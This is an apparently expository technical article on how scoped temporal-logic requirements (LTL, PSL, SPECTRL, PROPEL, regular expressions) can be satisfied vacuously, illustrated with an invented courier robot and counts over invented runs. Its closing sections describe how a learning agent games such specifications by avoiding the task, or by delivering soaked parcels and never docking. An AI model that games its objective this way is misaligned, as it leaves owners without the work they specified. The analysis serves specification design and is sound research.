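The global patterns F P and G ¬P have no trigger. Strengthening either one yields a formula that is false on every run, so the test never finds P irrelevant. Adding "after Q" introduces a trigger that may never occur in a run.

Adding a scope to the response pattern never turns a vacuous pass into a non-vacuous one. The pattern already has one trigger, P, and the scope adds a second. If P never occurs, the response holds vacuously both globally and in every scope, because no scope can contain P. In the table of witness formulas, every entry in the response column implies F P.

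To measure the effect on short runs, suppose the courier's runs last exactly four steps, with at most one of its four propositions true at each step. That makes 5⁴ = 625 possible runs. The counts below cover these invented runs, and "tested" means the run satisfies both the requirement and its witness formula.

| Requirement | Runs that satisfy it | Of these, tested |
|---|---|---|
| Never wet | 256 | 256 |
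| Never wet after pickup | 512 | 256 |
| A handover occurs | 369 | 369 |
| A handover occurs after pickup | 369 | 113 |
| Every wet step leads to a handover | 353 | 97 |
| Every wet step after pickup leads to a handover | 528 | 16 |

These are counts of possible runs, not probabilities, since a real robot doesn't choose its steps at random. Longer runs would also give a pickup and a wet step more chances to occur, but the direction of the result doesn't depend on run length.

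Every run that satisfies the global absence requirement G ¬P also satisfies absence in each of the catalogue's scopes, because an event that never occurs does not occur in any part of the run. Adding the scope to the robot's requirement doubles the number of satisfying runs, from 256 to 512. In 81 of the 256 added runs, the robot goes through the corridor first, then picks up a parcel and keeps it dry, which is what a designer has in mind when narrowing the requirement. In the other 175, the robot enters the corridor and never picks up anything.

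For existence, by contrast, the number of satisfying runs stays at 369, but the runs themselves change. The scoped version rejects "handover, pickup, –, –", which the global one accepts, and accepts "–, –, –, –", which the global one rejects. A scope can thus make an existence requirement stricter on runs where the opening event occurs, while exempting all others. It can also make a response requirement stricter on some runs. On "pickup, wet, dock, handover", the global response holds, but the response between pickup and docking fails because the handover comes too late. Such runs contain the trigger, so the stricter verdict removes no vacuous pass.

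The last row combines both triggers. Of the 528 satisfying runs, 256 have no pickup, 256 have a pickup but no wet step after it, and 16 test the requirement.

Engineers add scopes mostly to patterns that have no trigger of their own. In the survey by Dwyer and colleagues, 67 of the 73 scoped examples were absence, existence or universality patterns.

The replacement test misses one kind of vacuous satisfaction in unscoped formulas. If the building has no wet corridor, the robot satisfies G ¬wet whatever it does. Yet *wet* still matters under the test, because the strengthened formula is false. Detecting this case requires changing the system instead of the formula. Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, insert faults into a circuit and check whether machine-written assertions detect them.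 If too few do, a language model receives the undetected faults and strengthens the assertions.

In six of Krishnamurthy and colleagues' seven circuits, the assertions eventually caught at least 90% of the usable faults. In the seventh, a memory controller, they caught only 36.8%, mostly because the remaining faults changed timing in ways that had no visible effect within the steps the tool explored. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the assertions are weak. The researchers don't report how many of the original assertions were vacuous, but the idea applies directly to a courier robot. An engineer can change the robot's software so that it drives into the corridor, then check whether the requirement fails.

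### When a scope does help

A designer can replace a rare trigger with a scope, provided that the scope's opening event occurs on every run. Suppose a courier robot must come to the front desk whenever someone calls. Calls are rare, so G(call → F desk) is vacuously true on most runs. The designer replaces it with "after the start of the shift, the robot comes to the desk". Every run contains the start of a shift, so every run tests the new requirement, and a robot that stays in its dock all day now fails.

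Adding a scope removes vacuous satisfaction only if every run satisfies the scope's witness formula whatever the robot does, and the pattern inside the scope has either no inner trigger or one that is equally certain to occur. If the designer keeps the response pattern and writes "after the start of the shift, every call leads to a visit to the desk", the witness formula is F(start ∧ F call). When the shift starts at the first step, this reduces to F call, which is the same witness formula as without the scope.

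The new requirement also changes what the robot must do. A robot that visits the desk at eight and ignores a call at nine satisfies the new requirement but violates the original. The robot must now visit the desk even on days when nobody calls. Replacing the conditional duty with an unconditional one is worthwhile only if the visit is useful without a call.

The scope adds nothing in this example. If the opening event always occurs at the first step, "after Q" covers the whole run, and G(Q → G ¬P) is equivalent to G ¬P. The improvement came from dropping the trigger, and the global formula F desk would have worked equally well.

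The case for scoping is better when the opening event is certain to occur but comes later. Suppose a bell rings at noon on every run, and the corridor is wet only from then on. "After the bell, the robot never enters the corridor" is G(bell → G ¬wet). This requirement is narrower than G ¬wet because it lets the robot use the corridor in the morning. Its witness formula, F bell, is true on every run, so no run can satisfy it vacuously.

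This guarantee is easy to lose. If a run ends when the robot returns to its dock, the robot can return before noon, and the bell never rings. The scope "between the bell and docking" applies only if the robot docks after the bell, and the robot can choose not to. The scope "after the bell until docking" requires only that the bell ring while the robot is out of its dock, but the robot can prevent this by staying docked. In a finite model, a model checker can determine whether the guarantee holds by checking the witness formula on every run the robot could produce, not only on those of the given controller.

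The owner's original requirements fail the first condition because the robot decides whether to pick up a parcel. They would meet it if every run began with a pickup that the robot couldn't avoid. Otherwise, the owner has to make the specification require the opening event, for instance by adding the witness formula.

### One run and all runs

A vacuous pass may be harmless for a single run, but for a whole system it can indicate a fault. A day without callers is normal for the help desk, but if no caller could ever reach it, the phone line is broken. Beer and colleagues were checking entire designs, which probably explains how they could find a real fault behind every vacuous pass.

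A model checker reports a formula as vacuous only if the strengthened formula is true on every run of the system, so a single run that tests the requirement is enough to prevent the report. That threshold works for finding modelling errors, but it is too low for judging behaviour. If a courier picks up a parcel in one run out of a thousand and never gets it wet, it satisfies "never wet after pickup", and a vacuity check does not flag the formula.

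Bacchiani replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a vacuity score, the probability that the chosen part of the formula made no difference, given that the run satisfied the formula. If a courier satisfies the requirement on all of 100 test runs but picks up a parcel on only one, the score is 0.99. The score is undefined for an agent that never satisfies the formula, since it has no successful runs to examine.

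A high score may result from the building rather than the courier's behavior. Bacchiani therefore also computes a floor, the lowest score that any agent could reach while satisfying the formula with at least a given probability. If a parcel is waiting on only 30 of the 100 runs, and a robot could always carry it safely, the floor is 0.70. The courier with a score of 0.99 exceeds it by 0.29, the part of its vacuity that it could have avoided. One can compute the floor exactly for small, fully known environments, but this would be much harder for larger ones, where nobody can list all possible agents.

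Declarative process mining, which infers rules from records of how an organisation handles its cases, uses a finer unit, the activation. Its rules are often temporal patterns such as "every A is followed by a B", and an event *activates* a rule when it creates an obligation under it, as each A does here. Without this notion, a mining program would report many rules that seem to hold mainly because few cases activate them. Suppose that two claims in a log of 1,000 insurance claims contain a fraud alert, and that neither alert is followed by a letter. The rule "every fraud alert is followed by a letter" is true of 998 claims, or 99.8%, but it is false for both claims that activate it.

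For years researchers defined activation separately for each pattern. *Semantical Vacuity Detection in Declarative Process Mining* (Maggi, Montali, Di Ciccio and Mendling, 2016) defines it for any temporal formula on finite traces, which would include scoped ones. For "after pickup until docking", the natural unit to count is the interval. A witness formula has the same value whether the robot makes one pickup or ten, and the requirement is false whether the robot soaks one parcel or all of them. If it soaks one parcel of ten, counting activations gives ten obligations and one violation.

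## Scope variants that require the opening event

None of the five standard scopes requires an opening event. "Global" and "before R" don't have one, and the catalogue's formulas for the other three are true of every run without a Q. To make such a run fail, one needs a *requiring form*, a scoped formula that is false when the scope picks out no interval. The general way to build one is to add the scope's witness formula as a second condition. Some notations allow a shorter change, such as deleting a single symbol, but that symbol often controls something other than the opening event.

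### Adding the witness formula

The requiring form joins the witness formula for absence to the catalogue's formula with "and". The table shows the results for absence, simplified where possible. The counts refer to the 625 invented four-step runs of the courier, with *pickup* as Q, *dock* as R and *wet* as P.

| Scope | Requiring form of absence | Runs that satisfy the optional form | Runs that satisfy the requiring form |
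|---|---|---|---|
| Before R | ¬R ∧ (¬P U R) | 528 | 147 |
| After Q | ¬Q U (Q ∧ G ¬P) | 512 | 256 |
| Between Q and R | F(Q ∧ ¬R ∧ F R) ∧ G((Q ∧ ¬R ∧ F R) → (¬P U R)) | 609 | 97 |
| After Q until R | F(Q ∧ ¬R) ∧ G((Q ∧ ¬R) → (¬P W R)) | 527 | 271 |

"Between" has the most permissive optional form and the strictest requiring form. The optional form holds on every run with no pickup or no docking after the pickup, and the requiring form fails on all of these runs. "Before R" has no opening event, so its requiring form makes the closing event mandatory instead. A robot that keeps its parcels dry but never returns to the dock fails this form.

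The optional and requiring forms of "after Q" differ in one operator. If φ is the global formula of any pattern, the optional form is ¬Q W (Q ∧ φ) and the requiring form is ¬Q U (Q ∧ φ). On a run where Q never occurs, only the form with the weak until (W) holds. With the strong until (U), the owner's first requirement, a handover after pickup, becomes ¬pickup U (pickup ∧ F handover), and the number of satisfying runs falls from 369 to 113.

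Response and precedence also have an inner trigger, so a specification can require either the opening event alone or the trigger within the scope as well. For example, 528 of the 625 runs satisfy "after pickup, every wet step leads to a handover". Adding F pickup leaves the 272 runs in which the scope opens. Adding the full witness, F(pickup ∧ F wet), leaves only 16. The robot must then carry a parcel into the wet corridor to succeed, so an owner who wants dry parcels would choose F pickup.

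Requiring the opening event also changes when a run can fail. The optional form of "never wet after pickup" fails at the step where a robot that has picked up a parcel enters the corridor. The requiring form also fails if the robot never picks up a parcel, which cannot be known until the run ends. In a finite episode, a robot fails even if it was one step from the parcel shelf when time ran out.

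### Strong Existence

Bryndin's Strong Existence requires the opening event for one pattern, existence. He argues by analogy that, since "there is a P" is false of an empty set, one may also want existence to be false when the scope is absent. He keeps the catalogue's existence pattern and offers the strong one as an alternative that some users may find valuable.

| Scope | Strong Existence, strong scopes | Strong Existence, weak scopes |
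|---|---|---|
| Global | F P | F P |
| Before R | F R ∧ ¬(¬P U R) | F R ∧ ¬(¬P U R) |
| After Q | F(Q ∧ F P) | F(Q ∧ F P) |
| Between Q and R | F(Q ∧ ¬R ∧ F R) ∧ G((Q ∧ ¬R) → ¬(¬P U R)) | F(Q ∧ F R) ∧ G(Q → ¬(¬P U R)) |
| After Q until R | F(Q ∧ ¬R) ∧ G((Q ∧ ¬R) → ¬(¬P W R)) | F(Q ∧ (¬R ∨ F R)) ∧ G(Q → ¬(¬P W R)) |

The part ¬(¬P U R) means that P does not stay false until R. It is equivalent to the catalogue's ¬R W (P ∧ ¬R), and ¬(¬P W R) is equivalent to ¬R U (P ∧ ¬R).

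Bryndin derives each formula by translating "the set of intervals is not empty" into LTL and joining it to his formula for ordinary existence. For "after Q", the steps are short:

1. The scope is non-empty exactly when F Q is true.
2. Joining this to existence gives F Q ∧ (G ¬Q ∨ F(Q ∧ F P)).
3. F Q contradicts G ¬Q, so only F Q ∧ F(Q ∧ F P) remains.
4. F(Q ∧ F P) already implies F Q, which leaves F(Q ∧ F P).

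The published formula for the weak version of "after Q until R" can be shortened. Its condition ¬R ∨ F R is true at every step, because F R is true whenever R is, so the first half of the formula reduces to F Q. This is consistent with the weak scopes, in which every Q opens an interval, even an empty one.

Strong Existence "between pickup and docking" is false under both scopes when the only pickup happens in the dock, because the strong scope has no interval and the weak scope has an empty one. If the robot later makes an ordinary trip that includes a pickup, a handover and a docking, the property is true under the strong scope but still false under the weak scope because of the first pickup.

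Bryndin gives no strong version of absence, universality, precedence or response, but his condition for a non-empty scope doesn't mention the pattern, so it applies to all four. With strong scopes, this condition matches the witness formulas above in every case.

### The same switch in regular expressions

The catalogue's authors also published their patterns as regular expressions, which describe the permitted sequences of events. In the notation of Specification Patterns, `[-P,R]` stands for any event except P and R, a dot for any event at all, and a semicolon for "followed by". A star allows any number of repetitions, including none, a question mark allows one occurrence or none, and a vertical bar separates alternatives. Absence looks like this:

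- `[-R]* | [-P,R]*; R; .*` is the version for "before R". Either R never occurs, or no P comes before the first R.
- `[-Q]*; (Q; [-P]*)?` is the version for "after Q". Once Q has occurred, no P may follow.
- `([-Q]*; Q; [-P,R]*; R)*; [-Q]*; (Q; [-R]*)?` is the version for "between". It allows any number of completed intervals without P, and then possibly an unfinished one in which P may occur.
- `([-Q]*; Q; [-P,R]*; R)*; [-Q]*; (Q; [-P,R]*)?` is the version for "after until". It differs only in that the unfinished interval must be free of P as well.

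The question mark in the "after Q" expression lets a run end without a Q. Deleting it leaves `[-Q]*; Q; [-P]*`, which accepts only runs that contain Q. In the "before R" expression, the first alternative, `[-R]*`, covers runs without R, so deleting it makes R required. The remaining expression still accepts a run that starts with R, in which the interval before R is empty.

In "between", the star on the first group allows zero completed intervals, so writing the group once more in front of the starred one forces at least one. Deleting the question mark instead does not work, because the question mark makes a last interval that never closes optional. Without it, every run has to end in the middle of such an interval, so the expression accepts "pickup, wet" and rejects "pickup, handover, dock". In "after Q until R", either a completed or an unfinished interval is enough, so the requiring form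 needs two alternatives. One has at least one completed interval, and the other has none but ends in an unfinished one.

Each pattern has its own expression, and the switch isn't always in the same place:

- *Universality after Q* contains a question mark that has nothing to do with the scope. This version uses an event that makes the property true, and the question mark allows for a property that was true from the start. The switch is the alternative `[-Q]*`.
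- *Existence before R* is `[-R]* | [-P,R]*; P; .*`. Deleting the first alternative makes P compulsory but not R, so the run "handover" passes even though the robot never docks. Bryndin's Strong Existence rejects this run because it contains F R.
- *Precedence between Q and R* has a misprint. The expression lacks a pair of brackets around its two alternatives, and as a result it rejects the harmless sequence Q, R. The version for chains of events, further down the same page, has the brackets.

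The regular expressions also differ from the LTL formulas when the opening event repeats. The LTL formula for existence between pickup and docking rejects "pickup, handover, pickup, dock", but the regular expression accepts it because it treats everything from the first pickup to the docking as one interval. A requiring form built from the expression is therefore weaker than one built from the formula.

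### PROPEL and the Nullity option

PROPEL, a tool for writing property specifications, turns such choices into explicit options (Smith, Avrunin and colleagues, *PROPEL*). The specifier can edit each template as a finite automaton or as sentences in restricted English. The response template has six options and yields 64 variants.

One of these options, Nullity, determines whether the inner trigger must ever occur. The response automaton moves from its start state to a second state when the trigger occurs, and to a third when the response arrives. A run passes if it ends in an accepting state. The third state is accepting, the second isn't, and Nullity sets whether the start state is. In the English version, the choice is between "Action must occur at least once" and "Action may occur zero times". In the paper's lift example, the specifier lets the button go unpressed, so the start state is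 accepting.

To apply a scope, PROPEL adds a *scope state* in front of the pattern's automaton. For "after Q", the automaton ignores all events in this state until Q takes it to the pattern's start state. The nullity option therefore applies only after the scope has opened and has no effect on a run in which Q never occurs. Smith and colleagues describe only one option for the scope itself, which is whether it can occur repeatedly. They describe no way for the specifier to make the scope state non-accepting. Since PROPEL takes its scopes from the catalogue, the state is presumably accepting.

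The table shows the difference for the requirement "after pickup, every call from the recipient leads to a handover". The runs are invented, and the last column describes a modification that PROPEL does not offer.

| Run | Call may never occur | Call must occur | Call may never occur, scope state not accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| –, call, –, – | pass | pass | fail |
| pickup, –, –, – | pass | fail | pass |
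| pickup, call, handover, – | pass | pass | pass |

For "after Q", making the scope state non-accepting would produce the requiring form. This would not work for a repeatable "after Q until R", because the automaton returns to the scope state whenever an interval closes. A run in which a robot picked up a parcel, delivered it and docked would end in that state and fail. The automaton needs two copies of the state, a non-accepting one for the time before the first interval and an accepting one for afterwards. Removing the question mark from the regular expression for "between" caused the same problem.

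Nullity also determines how to treat empty intervals, for which Bryndin needed separate strong and weak scopes. If the closing event comes before the trigger, a response property holds when the trigger is optional and fails when it is compulsory. An absence property holds on an empty interval either way.

A later version of the tool deals with requirements that are too strict. Phan, Avrunin and Clarke (2008), in *Considering the Exceptional*, found that specifiers often got properties wrong because they overlooked exceptional events. One hospital rule required staff to obtain a patient's name before printing an identity band. The rule did not work for patients who arrived unconscious and without papers, so the revised version lists that case as an exception. An exception can also weaken a form that requires the opening event. If *empty* means that the robot has found the parcel shelf empty,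 F(pickup ∨ empty) is false for a robot that ignores a waiting parcel but true for one that had nothing to collect.

### A star for compulsory intervals

The option to require that an interval occur is older than the pattern catalogue. *An Interval Logic for Higher-Level Temporal Reasoning* (Schwartz, Melliar-Smith and colleagues, 1983) presents a logic whose basic formula, `[I] α`, means that α holds on the next interval I. If no such interval exists, the formula is true.

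The formula `*I`, which abbreviates `¬[I] false`, requires the interval to exist. If the interval exists, `[I] false` is false because *false* cannot hold on it, so `*I` is true. If the interval doesn't exist, `[I] false` is vacuously true, so `*I` is false. The replacement test in vacuity detection later used the same technique of substituting an impossible requirement for the real one.

The star can go on any part of an interval, which gives finer control than a single on/off choice for the whole interval. The term `pickup ⇒ dock` denotes the interval from the next pickup to the docking that follows it. Each formula in the table also requires the robot to stay dry during that interval. The runs in the table are invented.

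| Interval term | –, wet, –, dock | –, pickup, –, – | –, pickup, –, dock |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pickup ⇒ dock` | true | true | true |
| `pickup ⇒ *dock` | true | false | true |
| `*pickup ⇒ dock` | false | true | true |
| `*(pickup ⇒ dock)` | false | false | true |

When the star is on *dock*, the robot doesn't have to pick up a parcel, but if it does, it must return. Schwartz and colleagues place the star this way to require that an operation terminates once it has begun.

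Two features of the logic can surprise someone translating a requirement from LTL. An event is a change from false to true, so a robot that starts the run with *pickup* already true has not had a pickup event. Also, `[I] α` covers only the next interval, so covering every interval requires a G in front. If a star makes the pickup compulsory, as in `*pickup ⇒ dock`, the G requires another pickup after every step. Every finite run fails such a formula because Schwartz and colleagues extend the run by repeating its last state forever, which produces no more pickup events. Such a star belongs outside the G, in a separate condition that needs to hold only once.

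### Hardware languages and FRET

PSL, a standard language for hardware properties, marks its strong operators with an exclamation mark. `next_event(pickup)(always !wet)` means that the robot stays dry from the next pickup on, and it is true if no pickup occurs. `next_event!(pickup)(always !wet)` is false in that case. The two operators correspond to ¬Q W (Q ∧ φ) and ¬Q U (Q ∧ φ), so adding the exclamation mark to `next_event` makes an "after Q" property require Q, just as replacing W with U does.

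SystemVerilog assertions have a similar pair of operators, but these also differ when the event occurs more than once. The implication `|->` requires a property to hold after every match of a sequence and succeeds vacuously if there is no match. The followed-by operator `#-#` requires at least one match after which the property holds. If the sequence matches at each pickup, a robot that soaks its first parcel but keeps its second dry still satisfies the `#-#` version. Restricting the sequence to its earliest match with `first_match` avoids this problem.

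For a SystemVerilog assertion in its usual form, the simulator starts a new check at every clock tick. Ticks without a pickup pass vacuously with the implication but fail with followed-by. To avoid these failures, the engineer has to start the check once, at the beginning of the run, and let the sequence wait for the pickup.

NASA's FRET, a tool that translates restricted English into temporal logic, has scopes such as "in landing mode" that work like the catalogue's scopes. A requirement applies to the intervals when the mode is active, so it holds vacuously on a run that never enters the mode. If the mode has to occur, the engineer writes a separate requirement for it.

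### SPECTRL: a language without the optional form

Some languages for learning agents avoid the problem because they have no implication. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) presents SPECTRL, which compiles a task description into a reward function. Its example is a robot that must reach one place and then another while avoiding obstacles and keeping fuel in the tank. In a tutorial on the subject, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, give the formal definition, which has four constructs:

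| Construct | A finite run satisfies it when |
|---|---|
| Eventually b | some state satisfies the condition b |
| φ Ensuring b | the run satisfies φ and every state satisfies b |
| φ₁ ; φ₂ | the run splits into a first part that satisfies φ₁ and a remainder that satisfies φ₂ |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | the run satisfies at least one of the two |

Every specification is built from "Eventually". "Ensuring" only adds a restriction, a sequence needs both of its parts, and "or" needs one of its options, so a run that reaches none of a specification's goals fails it. A run with no pickup fails "Eventually pickup ; Eventually dock" but satisfies the LTL formula G(pickup → F dock).

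The specifier can still make the opening event optional, but has to write out the exemption: "(Eventually dock Ensuring ¬pickup) or (Eventually pickup ; Eventually dock)". This formula makes it clear that a robot may return to its dock without ever picking anything up, which the LTL implication allows only implicitly.

SPECTRL's sequences, however, do not tie a restriction to the moment when the opening event occurs. For example, the courier's second requirement is written as "Eventually pickup ; (Eventually dock Ensuring ¬wet)", and the hypothetical run "pickup, wet, –, dock" should violate the requirement. But the definition allows the run to be split at any point after the pickup. If it is split after the wet step, the first part contains a pickup and the second part reaches the dock without getting wet, so the run passes.

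Forbidding *wet* in both parts would close the gap, but it would also keep the robot out of the corridor before the pickup. A better solution is to include in the robot's state whether it is carrying a parcel. The specification "(Eventually pickup ; Eventually dock) Ensuring ¬(wet ∧ carrying)" then requires the pickup and forbids *wet* whenever the robot is carrying the parcel.

### Repairs that fail

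An extra condition can easily look as if it requires the opening event but still accept runs it should reject. The examples below use the courier and invented runs.

| Requirement | Faulty version or added condition | Run that wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|
| Never wet after pickup | F(pickup ∧ G ¬wet) | pickup, wet, pickup, – |
| Never wet between pickup and docking | add F pickup ∧ F dock | dock, pickup, wet, – |
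| Never wet between pickup and docking, for every parcel | add F(pickup ∧ ¬dock ∧ F dock) | pickup, dock, pickup, wet |

Replacing "always, if" with "eventually, and" gives F(pickup ∧ G ¬wet). This formula requires a pickup, but any pickup can satisfy it, including one after the robot has soaked a parcel. Of the 625 four-step runs, 272 satisfy it, 16 more than satisfy the correct formula that requires a pickup. The catalogue's faulty formula for precedence after Q has the same defect. Keeping "always" and changing only the implication to a conjunction is worse, since G(pickup ∧ G ¬wet) requires a pickup at every step.

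Adding F pickup ∧ F dock to the "between" formula requires both delimiters to occur, but in either order, so it accepts 178 runs instead of 97. In the 81 extra runs, every docking comes before every pickup, so the scope contains no interval, and in 14 of them the robot takes a parcel through the wet corridor. F(pickup ∧ F dock) requires the right order, but a run in which the robot picks up a parcel in its dock satisfies it immediately, so the correct witness includes ¬dock.

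Even with the correct witness, "between" protects only the parcels that reach the dock. On "pickup, dock, pickup, wet", the first trip satisfies the witness and the second never closes, so the formula ignores the soaked parcel. This is the only such run among the 97, but longer runs leave more room for a second trip. There are two ways to repair it:

- Adding G(pickup → F dock) makes every interval close, so a run that ends during a trip fails even if the parcel is dry.
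- Using the requiring form of "after pickup until docking" checks the unfinished trip as well and fails only if the parcel gets wet.

Response patterns also need a decision about whether to require the trigger. With F pickup added to "after pickup, every call leads to a handover", the run "pickup, –, –, –" passes because nobody called. This is the right verdict if the owner wants the robot to answer any calls that come. If the owner wants every run to test this behavior, F(pickup ∧ F call) can be added instead, but the robot can then fail because the recipient never called.

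## How a learning agent exploits an optional scope

In reinforcement learning, engineers usually translate a formula into a small state machine that tracks the run, and they reward the agent whenever the machine is in an accepting state. The machine for the courier's optional requirements starts in an accepting state, so a robot that never picks up a parcel receives as much reward as one that carries every parcel safely, and more if carrying a parcel involves any risk.

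### From formula to reward

Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2023), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, describe a typical procedure:

1. A program translates the formula into an *automaton*, a machine with a finite number of states. At each step of the run, the automaton reads which propositions are true and moves to its next state. Some of its states are *accepting*.
2. The automaton runs alongside the environment, and the learner observes the state of both. The automaton serves as a memory, for example of whether the robot has already picked up a parcel.
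3. The program pays a reward that depends on the accepting states.
4. An ordinary learning algorithm looks for the policy that collects the most reward.

Under certain assumptions, Hasanbeig and colleagues guarantee a policy that satisfies the formula as written with the highest achievable probability. If the formula has an optional scope, that probability is 1 whenever the agent can avoid the opening event, however hard the task inside the scope is.

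The automaton for "never wet after pickup", G(pickup → G ¬wet), has three states.

| State | Accepting | Next state if *pickup* | Next state if *wet* | Next state otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: no pickup so far | yes | Dry | Start | Start |
| Dry: pickup, and no wet step since | yes | Dry | Failed | Dry |
| Failed: a wet step after pickup | no | Failed | Failed | Failed |

An infinite run satisfies this formula if it visits accepting states infinitely often, and a finite run does if it ends in an accepting state. In the simplest reward scheme, the agent receives 1 at every step the automaton spends in an accepting state and 0 at every other step. A robot that stays in its dock keeps the automaton in Start, and a robot that carries a parcel along a dry route keeps it in Dry, so both receive 1 at each step.

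Most learning algorithms also discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ just below 1 for each step of delay. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) showed in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* that this can favour an unreliable policy over a reliable one if the unreliable policy's successful runs visit accepting states more often. They instead apply the discount once per visit to an accepting state, rather than once per step. A run that stays in accepting states forever then has a return of 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying every return by 1 − γ puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, where it approximates the probability of satisfying the formula.

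Suppose that γ is 0.99 and that the robot in its dock has a scaled return of 1. Another robot picks up parcels and gets one wet on 5% of its runs, after ten steps in accepting states. Its scaled return is 0.95 + 0.05 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰), or about 0.955. The learner should therefore stay in the dock, even though the discounting works as intended.

Formulas without an optional scope usually cause the opposite difficulty. The automaton for F handover doesn't accept until the handover, so an untrained agent may see no reward for a long time. *Deep Policy Optimization with Temporal Logic Constraints* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by rewarding progress. Its method looks for loops in the automaton that pass through an accepting state and gives a share of the reward for each transition along the best loop. In a small grid world, agents with this reward reached an accepting state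 1.08 times per run on average, compared with 0.04 times for the baseline. For the courier, however, "remain in Start" is already such a loop and has only one transition, so the method would give the full reward for each step of waiting.

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) trains one agent to follow many formulas, including ones it has not seen before. The method lists the ways to reach and repeat an accepting loop, each as a sequence of things to reach and things to avoid, and follows the one with the highest estimated value. For the courier, one of the listed ways would be "reach any step without a pickup, and avoid pickup". In practice, the method drops an item from the "avoid" list unless it would lower the estimated value by at least 0.4. A 5% risk is well below that threshold, so the agent would be free to pick up a parcel but would have no reason to.

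Another reward scheme, from *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018), excludes optional scopes altogether. It gives a reward of 1 when the formula becomes certain to hold. This works only for *co-safe* formulas, whose satisfaction can be confirmed after a finite number of steps. "Never wet after pickup" is not co-safe, because a robot that has kept its parcels dry so far may still soak one later. The co-safe formula ¬pickup U (pickup ∧ (¬wet U dock)) could replace it, and requires both the pickup and the docking. A co-safe formula can still contain a condition that the agent can avoid, however. For example, (wet → F handover) U dock is co-safe, and a robot that goes straight to the dock satisfies it without ever getting wet.

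### The courier's policies compared

The comparison uses the owner's second requirement, that between pickup and docking the robot never enters the wet corridor. In a hypothetical building, a dry route leads from the parcel shelf past the recipient to the dock. On 5% of trips, something on the way to the recipient forces the robot into the wet corridor.

The automaton for "between" needs one more state than the one for "after until". A wet step with a parcel on board moves the automaton to a state called Soaked, from which only docking leads to Failed. Soaked is an accepting state, so the agent receives full reward for the wet step and every later step until it docks. The agent loses reward only when it docks, so the learner associates the loss with docking.

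The table gives the probability that each policy satisfies the formula, with and without the witness formula that turns an optional form into a requiring form.

| Policy | Between | After until | Between, with witness | After until, with witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Never pick up a parcel | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (b) Pick up, use the wet corridor, never dock | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (c) Pick up, take the dry route, dock | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
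| (d) Complete one trip as in (c), then pick up again, use the wet corridor, never dock | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| (e) Pick up, then stay at the shelf | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Policy (c) is the only one that does what the owner wants, but it isn't the best policy under either optional form. "Between" gives the same score to a robot that never leaves its dock and to one that carries a parcel through water. "After until" rejects carrying the parcel through water but still ranks the robot that stays in its dock above policy (c).

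With the witness formula added, policy (a) scores zero under both patterns. "Between" with its witness still doesn't distinguish (c) from (d), whose second trip never closes. "After until" with its witness rejects (d) but gives a perfect score to (e), in which the robot picks up a parcel and stands still. The owner's first requirement, a handover after pickup, excludes (e). With both requirements and the witness, the robot's best possible score is 0.95, which it can reach only by delivering a parcel.

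Even then, a second trip lowers the score, because a robot that makes two trips as in (c) keeps both parcels dry with probability 0.95², or about 0.90. The learner therefore does best to make one trip and stop. Under "between" with its witness, the robot can make a second trip and still score 0.95 if it stays away from the dock whenever the second parcel gets wet.

Each scoped requirement that a designer adds to make the robot's work safer also increases the robot's incentive to avoid work, unless the specification rewards the work itself. For example, if ten requirements apply after pickup and the robot meets each with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it meets all ten with probability of about 0.60. A robot that never picks up a parcel meets all ten with certainty.

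### When the dry route never fails

If the dry route is perfectly reliable, policies (a) and (c) both score 1 under the optional forms. The formula then favors neither, and training may well produce the careful courier.

Bacchiani proves a general version of this result. If every run that satisfies one formula also satisfies a weaker one, then any policy that satisfies the stronger formula with certainty is optimal for both. A requiring form is stronger than the corresponding optional form, so the theorem applies whenever some policy satisfies the requiring form with certainty. It is mainly useful as a warning to experimenters. If two agents, one trained on each form, behave differently, the difference may only reflect which of several equally good policies each agent happened to learn.

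The theorem no longer applies at a success rate of 0.95, because no policy that has to deliver a parcel is certain to satisfy the requiring form. An agent trained on the optional form should then learn to avoid the task, while one trained on the requiring form should learn to do it. A test in an easy simulator can therefore miss the loophole, because the agent benefits from using it only when the task gets harder.

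Bacchiani also shows that a common kind of extra reward does not break the tie. It adds reward when the agent moves closer to acceptance and subtracts it when the agent moves away, using a potential that depends only on the current state and time. Over a whole run the intermediate rewards cancel out, and the total is a fixed amount plus a multiple of the probability of satisfying the formula, so the same policies remain optimal.

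Exploration during training may break the tie in favour of waiting, because learning agents try random actions to discover better ones. Suppose the dry route runs beside the wet corridor for 20 steps, the robot takes a random action at 10% of its steps, and one random action in four leads into the corridor. The robot then stays dry for the whole stretch with probability 0.975²⁰, or about 0.60. A robot in its dock, far from the shelf, can take random actions without penalty.

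Whether this matters depends on the algorithm. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will act optimally afterwards, so random mistakes should not affect its final estimates. SARSA uses the actions the agent actually takes, so its estimates reflect those mistakes. For a SARSA learner, picking up a parcel would look like a gamble with 60% odds even if the finished robot would never fail. The effect shrinks as the learner takes fewer random actions, but by then it may have little experience of carrying parcels.

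### Adding a separate reward for deliveries

One remedy is to reward the robot for deliveries and use the formula only as a constraint. Shah and colleagues study this combination by adding the ordinary reward to a term for the formula, weighted by λ. They prove that if λ is large enough, the best policy collects the most ordinary reward *among the policies most likely to satisfy the formula*. The proof assumes a gap in value between those policies and all others.

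This ordering is a problem for the courier. The highest achievable probability of satisfying the optional form of "after pickup until docking" is 1, so a policy that risks a wet parcel on 5% of trips is eliminated before deliveries are counted, and the remaining policies never deliver anything.

The result under "between" is different and arguably worse. A robot that picks up parcels, hands them over and never docks satisfies the formula with certainty, whichever corridor it uses. The agent learns whichever qualifying policy makes the most deliveries. If the wet corridor is the shorter way to the recipient, the robot keeps delivering soaked parcels and never returns to its dock.

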